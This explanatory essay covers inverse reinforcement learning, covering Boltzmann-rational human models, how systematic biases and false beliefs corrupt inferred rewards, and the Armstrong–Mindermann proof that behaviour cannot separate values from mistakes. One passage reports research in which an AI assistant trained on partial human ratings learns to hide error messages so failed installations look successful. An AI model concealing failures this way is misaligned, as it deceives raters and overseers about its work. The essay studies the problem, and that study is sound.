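# Learning human values from imperfect behaviour: whether human mistakes defeat the method, and whether the error can be fixed

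## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person values from their behaviour. Suppose a computer learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, which show where the car was, what nearby traffic was doing, and how the driver steered and braked. The computer estimates how much the driver cares about arriving early, keeping a safe distance and staying in lane, then drives in the way that best serves those priorities.

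Drivers brake late, misjudge gaps and miss exits. A computer that treats every action as a good choice will record some of these mistakes as things the driver wants. Researchers disagree about whether this problem defeats the method or can be fixed with a better account of human error.

### States, actions and rewards

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. For the car, this is its position and speed and those of the cars around it. An action, a, is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A reward function, r(s, a), gives a numerical score for taking an action in a state, and in IRL it stands for what the person values. The last element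 is the probability that a given action in one state leads to some other state.

Good driving means looking further ahead than the next second, so the quantity to maximise is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts at γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 today. The value of following a policy is then the average, over everything that chance might do, of

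r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A closely related number, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward a driver can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on.

Reinforcement learning searches for the best policy for a given reward function. IRL does the reverse, searching for a reward function that would explain a given policy or, more realistically, a limited set of demonstrations (recorded stretches of behaviour).

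### Why not simply copy the driver?

Imitation learning is a more direct method. It fits a rule that predicts the driver's action in each state, then follows that rule, without using a reward function.

One argument for the longer route is that the world changes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out that retracing an expert's path on a highway would not work, because the traffic is different every time. The trade-offs behind the path do carry over. A survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), describes a starker case with a simulated four-legged "ant". When experimenters disabled two of its legs after training, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, while one that had learned a portable reward function developed a new crawling gait.

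Writing the reward function by hand would also allow this, but it is hard to do. For driving, Abbeel and Ng listed following distance, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and several other concerns. They said they could drive competently but could not confidently specify how to weigh these concerns against each other.

The more ambitious argument is that a machine might outperform the person. A program that copies a driver reproduces the driver's lapses along with the skill, whereas one that has correctly inferred the driver's goal can search for a better way to reach it. But this only works if the program can identify which actions were lapses, which requires an assumption about how people make mistakes.

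### The Boltzmann-rational model

Researchers use the term "human model" for this assumption about how a person's values lead to their actions. The crudest human model assumes that people always take the best action. If a driver misses an exit by mistake, this model rules out every reward function under which leaving the motorway was the best action, including the driver's own.

Most work therefore uses the Boltzmann-rational model, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as the most popular model of random choice in reward inference. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and mistakes are random:

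P(a given s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

The parameter β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person's choices approach optimal ones.

If stopping at an amber light is worth 2 to a driver and driving through is worth 1, then with β = 1 the probability of stopping is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3 it rises to about 0.95. The probability also rises with the stakes. If stopping were worth 5 instead of 2, the driver with β = 1 would stop about 98% of the time. Serious mistakes are therefore rarer than minor ones in this model, which is a large part of its appeal.

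The formula has two different justifications. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from a person who settles for results that are good enough. Among all the choice patterns that reach a given average reward, the formula gives the one that builds in no further assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer can only partly see. If the hidden reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-random to the observer. The same behaviour, such as the driver going through the amber light, is therefore a slip on the first account, but on the second the driver had a reason that the recording missed.

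### From frequencies to rewards

Now run the amber-light example backwards. A learner has watched the driver meet 100 amber lights, stopping at 73 and driving through 27. Write d for the unknown gap in value between stopping and driving through. For any candidate d, the model gives the probability of seeing exactly this record:

[1 / (1 + e^(−βd))]^73 × [1 / (1 + e^(βd))]^27

Maximum likelihood picks the d that makes the record most probable, which is the d at which the model's stopping rate equals the observed 73%. This gives βd = ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If β is 1, the learner's estimate is that stopping is worth about 1 more than driving through, which matches the gap the example started from.

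If β is 2, however, the same record implies a gap of only about 0.5. These choice frequencies determine only the product of β and d, so the learner has to get β from another source or assume it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes using a fixed β as standard practice, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), assuming a high β for a person who often erred led to poor estimates of the reward, while assuming a low β was reasonable even for a person who made no errors.

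Real driving involves long chains of choices, so the learner has to guess a reward function, compute the behaviour it implies, compare that with the recordings, and repeat with an adjusted guess. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units logged over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They scored each route by a weighted sum of features such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. If the drivers covered more interstate miles than the current weights predicted, the algorithm raised the weight on interstate miles. It adjusted the other weights in the same way until the predicted totals matched the recorded ones.

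Their variant applies the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single turns, so equally good routes are equally likely. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, but two of them share their first road. A driver who picks turn by turn under the Boltzmann rule takes the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The whole-route version gives each route a one-in-three chance.

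On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The first model predicted routes better, but this cannot confirm that its weights reflect what the drivers care about, because nobody knows their true reward function.

### Four ways of falling short

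*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as optimal behaviour plus decision noise. The noise covers random slips, such as a driver glancing away at the wrong moment or missing an exit they normally take. These slips have no consistent direction, so they average out over enough recordings.

Systematic biases do not average out, since they push the same way each time. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it to the last day. They gave her choices to a learning algorithm that assumed optimal behaviour with random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the bother of doing it. When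 she did finish, it attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. *Human irrationality* similarly treats other biases as changes to the calculation by which a person plans. For instance, one simulated person inflates or deflates the chance of an outcome according to how good it would be, and another looks only at the immediate reward.

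People with sound values and reasoning can also make mistakes because their beliefs are false. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. *More Than Irrational* (2025) argues that much apparently irrational behaviour comes from false beliefs caused by missing or mistaken memories.

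Limited ability can also mislead the learner. A driver who cannot reverse into a tight parking space will drive past it. If the learner assumes the driver could have parked there, it will naturally infer that the driver strongly dislikes the space.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone what kind of mistake a person has made, or whether they were acting on a preference instead. A driver who follows the car in front closely may have drifted forward for a moment, may habitually overrate the brakes, may not know that the road is icy, or may be bad at judging distance in the dark. The driver may also be in a hurry and accept the risk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and that inferring their values accurately requires richer models.

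Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of simulated driving in each of five styles, including "Nice", which put avoiding collisions first, and "Nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. Their algorithm correctly gave collisions a negative weight for the nice driver (−0.077) and a positive weight for the nasty one (+0.234). But the algorithm uses only how often each feature occurs, so it would also give collisions a positive weight for a clumsy driver who dislikes crashing but produces the same totals as the nasty driver.

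### Why even a perfect driver leaves the reward uncertain

Even if the driver never erred and the recordings never ended, many reward functions would fit the driver's behaviour. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. The Boltzmann model rules that one out, because under it a driver with nothing at stake would act at random, but many others remain. In a road network with 1,000 states and five actions in each, the driver's policy contains 4,000 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. That is too few to determine the 5,000 unknowns in the reward function.

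The leftover freedom has a known form. Attach any number h(s) to each state and change the reward to

r(s, a) + γ × [average of h over the next state] − h(s)

Leaving discounting aside, paying a driver 5 for joining the ring road and charging 5 for leaving it does not change the driver's best policy. The payment and the charge cancel on any trip that begins and ends in town, so no recording of such trips could reveal whether they exist.

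Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. If roadworks turn the entry ramp back into town, for example, a program whose reward function gives 5 points for taking the ramp could circle through it indefinitely, collecting the points without ever reaching the place where they are deducted. Rawat and Rust also describe remedies. The learner can set the reward of one reference action in every state, or watch the same person in two environments that respond differently enough, which determines the reward up to a constant.

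These remedies do not address human error, because they take the human model as correct and only determine which rewards remain possible under it. By the sixth day, the learner watching Alice was confident in a wrong answer because its human model was wrong, and each further day of waiting had made it more confident.

### How the method developed

Stuart Russell posed the problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later Ng and Russell gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, described the full set of reward functions that fit a given policy, and proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They already regarded imperfect behaviour as an important open problem, as The Gradient's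 *Learning from humans* notes.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour, supposing only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". They also aimed for less. Their algorithm guarantees performance close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, but doesn't guarantee finding that function. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used a probability model to account for noisy demonstrations, but it still treats every imperfection as noise.

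There are three positions on systematic human mistakes. The first is that they cause a fundamental error in the inferred values, because behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, a claim that has been formally proved. The second is that the error shrinks as the model of the human includes more of the mistakes people really make. The third is that the learner should also use other evidence, as in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where a robot starts out unsure of a person's reward function and works with that person.

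## The case that human mistakes corrupt the values inferred

Many complaints about IRL are that it has too few recordings, too little computing power, or hardly any data on the rare situations that matter most. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes away these shortages. It gives the learner unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table listing what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner's task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

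Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because every real learner faces a harder version, and he thinks even the easy one is far from solved. The table contains far more than any set of recordings could. It includes what the driver would do in emergencies they have never met and, since hearing a question is also an observation, every answer they would give about their own priorities. But nothing in it marks which entries are mistakes.

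### Why perfect prediction gives only a copy

A program that followed the table would only imitate the driver, which is enough if the aim is to match an expert. Christiano is concerned with cases where people want a machine to make better decisions than any available expert. In those cases, a more accurate model of the person stops helping, because even a perfect model would only reproduce the person's decisions.

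To do better, the program needs a basis for changing the driver's late braking but keeping the wide gap the driver leaves around cyclists. Only the human model can provide this, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" and objects to treating it as an afterthought.

Researchers normally choose the model that predicts best, but that doesn't work here because two models of a person can make the same predictions about everything the person will do and still differ on which parts were mistakes. Christiano also doubts that anyone can simply write down the right model. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution, and he expects a full account of how people depart from their goals to be about as hard to write as a full account of human behaviour. He thinks the likeliest principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success,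 which is no use to a machine meant to help people. He offers his view of the difficulty as a judgement, without proof.

He did expect ordinary progress in AI to make human behaviour fairly predictable, and it has. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on participants left out of its training data, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

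Some of those specialised models contain an explicit theory of how people choose badly. One used prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. Centaur has no such theory built in. Its training rewarded matching each recorded response, whether the participant was careful or confused. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They point out that the same method could fit behaviour that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Their complaint is about psychology, but it also applies to inferring values, because a method that can fit any regular pattern gives no grounds for calling one of those patterns a mistake.

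Models have also become better at predicting particular individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes language-model "twins" that answer questions as a specific person would. One set reproduced people's survey answers 86% as often as those people reproduced their own when asked again. Even a twin that reached 100% would only be copying the person's answers, and would be no better at telling the person's values from their errors.

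### A driver at a stop sign

A short calculation shows how a learner can end up driving worse than the person it learned from. A driver reaches a stop sign at a quiet junction. Rolling through saves time worth 1 to the driver, but risks a crash that would cost 10,000. The true chance of a crash is 1 in 2,000, so rolling has an expected crash cost of 5 and a net value of −4. The driver wrongly believes that the chance is 1 in 100,000. On that belief the expected crash cost is only 0.1, and rolling seems to be worth 0.9. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of rolling through as

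1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71

The learner observes the 71% and works backwards. To keep things simple, suppose it already knows β and the value of the time saved, so the only unknown is the crash cost, C. It assumes that the driver knows the true risk. A rate of 71% implies that rolling is worth 0.9 to the driver, so

1 − C/2,000 = 0.9, which gives C = 200

The learner underestimates how bad the driver considers a crash by a factor of 50, the same factor by which the driver underestimates the risk. More recordings will only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong figure.

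A perfect planner, a program that always picks the action with the highest expected value, would roll through every junction if given this figure, because rolling looks worth 0.9 each time. Its true expected loss would be 4 per junction. The driver stops 29% of the time and loses 2.84 on average, as would a program that copied the driver. The planner does worse because it treats the driver's occasional stops as random slips and eliminates them.

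The damage is greater where a crash is more likely. At a blind junction with a crash risk of 1 in 250, the planner calculates the value of rolling through as 1 − 200/250 = 0.2 and does so. The true value is 1 − 10,000/250 = −39.

| | Expected loss at the quiet junction (risk 1 in 2,000) | Expected loss at the blind junction (risk 1 in 250) |
|---|---|---|
| The driver, or a copy of the driver | 2.84 (rolls 71% of the time) | 21.4 (rolls 55% of the time) |
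| Perfect planner, crash cost set at 200 | 4 (always rolls) | 39 (always rolls) |
| Perfect planner, crash cost set at 10,000 | 0 (always stops) | 0 (always stops) |

The driver's figures for the blind junction assume the same fifty-fold underestimate there, which makes the believed risk 1 in 12,500.

A second driver knows the real risks and makes only random slips. Rolling is worth −4 to this driver, who therefore does it about 1.8% of the time. The learner solves 1 − C/2,000 = −4 and gets the correct cost of 10,000. Its planner always stops, which improves on the driver's behaviour, as IRL is meant to do. The learner used the same equation for the first driver, and the only difference is that its assumption about the driver's beliefs is now true.

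Checking the learner's predictions would not have exposed the error, because the first driver's behaviour depends only on the believed risk multiplied by the crash cost. That product is 0.1 for a risk of 1 in 2,000 and a cost of 200, and also for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 10,000. Both explanations therefore predict that the driver rolls 71% of the time. If the driver underestimates every risk fifty-fold, both also predict 55% at the blind junction, so testing the learner on new junctions would not reveal the error either.

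The driver may not discover the mistake through experience. Someone who rolls through the quiet junction 1,000 times has about a 61% chance of never crashing there.

### Wrong about actions, wrong about information

Steinhardt and Evans write that a learner can misunderstand what actions are open to a person, what information they have, or what their long-term plans are.

A robot can be mistaken about which actions a person was choosing between simply because it overlooks what the person failed to notice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who sees only one of two packets of peanuts and buys it. That packet has flashier packaging, costs more and holds fewer peanuts, so a robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a liking for all three.

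They then simulated a version of this on a grid containing lava. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so never thought of a route that avoided the lava. The best route the person did consider was a long one through some lava. The learner treated the lava-free route as one the person had considered and rejected, and this one mistake made it infer badly wrong rewards. In the worst cases, this kind of error led the learner to infer the opposite of the truth. When Freedman and colleagues generated the option sets at random, though, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, because the learner's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its best policy. The averages differed because of a few very bad cases.

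A learner must also determine what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans describe a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. The learner has to determine whether the blow is evidence about the pilot's values. If it uses ready-made software to label the actions in the video, it accepts that software's answer unchecked, and it never observes the mental process that would settle the question.

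The stop-sign driver illustrates the second misunderstanding, about information. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) looked for similar false beliefs in twelve volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The volunteers crashed often and appeared to underestimate gravity. The researchers searched for a version of the game's physics in which the players' actions would have made sense, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game. Software then translated each keypress into whatever action would produce the result the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

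In a separate simulated navigation task, a standard IRL algorithm failed to learn the rewards of someone who acted sensibly on false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues recovered the rewards by estimating the beliefs first, but they had to watch the person perform tasks whose rewards they already knew. Nobody has such tasks for most of what people value.

Some false beliefs fade with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about a person who is still finding out what works, such as someone sampling film genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by noting what the person did last time in the same situation, but no method can guarantee learning how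 much better that action is than the alternatives. At the stop sign, the observer could learn that stopping is right at the quiet junction without learning the crash cost, which it would need at any other junction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do give a method that recovers the relative sizes of the rewards, but it needs the stronger assumption that the person's estimates converge on the truth and their choices follow the Boltzmann rule. A driver who never crashes has little experience that would bring their estimate of the crash cost closer to the truth.

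The same problem arises when people judge a machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters see only part of what happened. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and a rater who sees no error message thinks success is 80% likely. A failed installation with its errors hidden then gets an average rating of 8. The reward function learned from such ratings measures how good the work looks to the rater, so a program that maximises it will learn to hide errors.

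Lang and colleagues prove that, in settings like this, a policy which maximises the learned reward but falls short of the true optimum will make its results look better than they are, spend effort on making a good impression, or both. By contrast, when raters see everything and err only at random, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best policy. Knowing exactly what the raters believe sometimes restores this guarantee, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains.

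### Ninety-nine boring days

The third misunderstanding concerns long-term plans. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but it has to work out how each day's task serves the goal. If small errors in that reasoning cause two wrong predictions, it will be right on only 98 days. Anyone choosing between the models by accuracy would then pick the one that gets the person's values wrong.

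The first learner's mistake becomes apparent when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal opens up, the learner will predict that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task. An assistant built on that learner might even look for more boring tasks to offer the person.

The available data makes this worse, because internet companies hold short snapshots of many people, and these rarely show a plan from beginning to end. When a company does follow one person for years, it mainly sees what they do online. It may have a record of a student reading course notes every evening, but not of the exam or the job that followed.

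Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a learner with the right goal to also get the details right, such as which notes the student reads and in what order, and so to score higher on a finer measure of accuracy. But they give a historical case in which a more realistic model did worse. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. Centaur is a more recent case, and closer to the subject. It predicted people's choices more accurately than psychological models that try to describe the processes behind those choices, which Centaur does not try to do.

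A model could predict a person's behaviour perfectly under every imaginable change of circumstances and still get their values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or feels sure that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but most people would still not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They reject the theory because of what they know about addiction, and that knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption or a test on data. Alice's procrastination is a milder case, because a better model of her bias did keep the learner from concluding that she didn't care. Steinhardt and Evans also mention proposals, some of them Christiano's, to learn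 from the choices people make after long reflection.

### Why narrow tasks have worked so far

Christiano accepts that IRL already works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He says it can work for driving from point A to point B, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. Those decisions have consequences well beyond any simple domain. A city's street layout, for example, affects rents, commuting and who lives near whom for generations, and a learner studying past planners would have to decide how many of these effects the planners intended.

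*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is a much larger successor to the taxi-route study by Ziebart and colleagues. It describes a reward function learned from about 110 million trips on a road network with some 200 million states. The researchers compared this with an earlier method that chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned function's suggested route exactly matched the driver's on about 50% of car trips, up from about 43% with the earlier method, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%.

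This is a success by the measure used, which was agreement with what drivers did. If drivers habitually miss a better road, a program that also misses it is counted as correct. The researchers removed noisy and poor routes from the data and still expected their system to learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. The trips also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so some of the agreement may reflect the app's own advice.

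An inferred reward can be wrong and still produce the right routes. In one example, from Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm attached a large positive reward to the gated stretch, and its suggested routes came out right. Drivers don't value going through the gate, and the reward only cancelled out the penalty caused by the map error. If someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, it could start to distort the routes.

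In a narrow task, a learner can have the wrong values for a long time without anyone noticing, provided conditions stay as they were in training and the aim is to do roughly what people already do. The argument about mistakes concerns machines that enter new situations or are meant to outperform the people they learned from.

Christiano may also concede too much about driving. In the simulated driving tests of *Human irrationality*, assuming random noise for a driver with a systematic bias badly harmed the inference, and the stop-sign driver is only trying to get from A to B. Drivers who pick a slow road lose a few minutes, find out the same day and can choose better tomorrow. But a driver who underestimates the danger of a junction may go decades without a correction, so the false belief persists and so does the behaviour that the learner records.

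## The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Christiano judged that finding a person's values would be very hard even for a learner given the person's complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove part of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They show that a learner that can predict everything a person would ever do still cannot rule out any reward function, unless it assumes something about how the person pursues their goals. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not solve the problem.

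### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions, a reward function R and a planner p. R takes values between −1 and 1 here. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including false beliefs, procrastination and limited skill. The perfect planner in the stop-sign example is a special case.

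The learner knows the person's policy, π, which for simplicity always gives the same action in the same state. A planner and a reward function are compatible with that policy if

p(R) = π

The learner has to work backwards from π to p and R. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

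Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. It works because a planner is a function that describes what the person would do under every set of values they might have had, while the learner sees only one of its outputs. That output is what the person does with their actual values, which the learner doesn't know.

The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner that can produce the observed policy, there is a reward function under which it does. The learner at the stop sign assumed that the driver knew the true risk and found a crash penalty of 200 that fitted the driver's behaviour exactly, but this fit was not evidence that the assumption was right.

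Watching a rational person in enough different environments removes most of the ordinary ambiguity about their rewards. The ambiguity between values and mistakes remains, because the planner in the proof can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment.

A learner that works with probabilities has the same difficulty. To calculate how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, it must average over all the planners the person might have:

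P(π | R) = sum over all p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is the probability the learner gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. It amounts to an assumption about how people make mistakes, and the formula cannot be calculated without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for this assumption with David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced from facts about what is.

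### A driver who always speeds

Suppose a driver always speeds. The driver may enjoy speed and be good at getting what they want. Or they may have no preference and speed automatically. Or they may hate speed but be perfectly anti-rational, always doing whatever they like least.

These explanations predict the same driving on every road, but they imply different ways of helping the driver. A self-driving car should go fast for the driver who enjoys speed and slowly for the driver who hates it, while the speed doesn't matter to the indifferent driver. Many people would suggest another explanation, that the driver likes arriving early and underestimates the danger, but the recordings fit it no better than the others.

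Asking the driver is not enough to settle the question, because a complete policy already includes the driver's answers. An anti-rational driver who hates speed would say "I love driving fast" if that was the answer they least wanted to give.

### How much a machine could lose

Armstrong and Mindermann take their estimate of the possible damage from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

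max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × [max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)]

A ten-stretch road trip shows why. One passenger gets +1 for each stretch driven fast and −1 for each driven slowly, and another has the opposite tastes. The car doesn't know which of them is on board. If it drives fast all the way, it scores 10 with the first passenger but −10 with the second, who could have had 10. The regret is then 20, the highest possible on this trip. If the car drives five stretches fast and five slowly, it scores 0 with either passenger and the regret is 10. Any other mix raises the regret above 10 for one of them. The general proof relies on the same symmetry, since for every reward function the learner must also allow for its exact opposite.

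This is a worst case that includes reward functions nobody has. It also applies to every policy a machine could follow, including a faithful copy of the driver. So the result limits what a machine can guarantee if it assumes nothing about people, but it doesn't estimate how much harm an actual learner would do.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Learning theory has many results like the first theorem, called "no free lunch" theorems. They show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no method of finding patterns beats any other. The usual solution is Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler explanations. We might hope this works here too, because "the driver wants to get home safely but underestimates risk" sounds like a much simpler explanation than "the driver does the opposite of what they want in every situation".

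Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million repetitions of "ab" have a very short program, whereas a million random letters need a program about as long as the text. They construct three absurd planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, and show that all three are close to the simplest possible.

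Two of these use a reward function built from the driver's behaviour. In the first, the reward is 1 for whatever the driver does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the planner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, the reward is −1 for whatever the driver does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the planner is reversed, meaning it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

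| Degenerate pair | What it implies about a driver who misses an exit | What a machine serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere | The driver did not care about the exit or anything else | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
| The greedy planner, with 1 for whatever the driver does | The driver wanted to miss the exit | Copy the driver, missed exits included |
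| The reversed planner, with −1 for whatever the driver does | The driver wanted to do anything except what they did | Avoid whatever the driver would do |

The degenerate pairs are provably about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only that program and a short instruction, such as "return this policy whatever the reward".

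Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for the driver's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 100, and turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes 200. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,200, so they are within 300 bits of the minimum however the driver's mind works.

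Another result concerns the sensible explanation itself. Take a realistic planner p and the driver's true reward function R. Now define −p as the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new pair produces the same behaviour but reverses every value, so a driver who wants to avoid crashes would instead be one who wants to crash but consistently fails to. Describing this pair takes little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the true pair.

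Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Counting running time as well as length still allows the degenerate pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could get around this by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

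Requiring that people be reasonably good at getting what they want excludes the driver who does the opposite of everything they want, along with the reversed version of the sensible explanation. But it still allows the greedy planner, which makes the driver's behaviour perfectly optimal. The requirement therefore pushes the learner towards recording every mistake as a preference, which is the error it was meant to prevent.

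### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the driver's true planner and reward function, and every other pair requires a very long program. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large.

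They therefore restrict the result to languages in which a few basic operations are short to write, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating both. They call a language c-reasonable if the conversions they use never add more than c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question.

Even a small constant can matter, because when researchers turn program length into probability, each extra bit usually halves an explanation's starting probability. A difference of 10 bits makes an explanation about 1,000 times less likely, so a language that took 10 extra bits to write the reversed pair would strongly favour the sensible one. But ordinary languages can express "choose the largest" and "choose the smallest" equally briefly, so there is no reason to expect them to favour the sensible pair. A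 designer who picked a language because it made sensible explanations of people short would be building an assumption about people into the language.

### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. They also conjecture, on mostly qualitative grounds, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour the absurd explanations. They note that a formal definition of "sensible" would probably itself solve the problem.

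The first argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would have to include the size of this bias for each kind of purchase. But the person's policy already contains those sizes, because they affect what the person pays. So the argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy.

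The second argument addresses that gap. Deciding which parts of the behaviour are mistakes requires many judgements that the behaviour does not determine, and people make these judgements differently. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a sensible decomposition depends on who makes it, the decomposition must contain information that the policy lacks.

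Their remaining argument is that philosophers and scientists have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. They call this indicative rather than a proof, which seems fair, since there could be a simple theory that nobody has thought of.

Much of the case against Occam's razor holds even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible pair were just as simple as the degenerate ones, all of them and the sensible pair's reversed version would be almost equally simple, and the learner would still need another way to choose between them.

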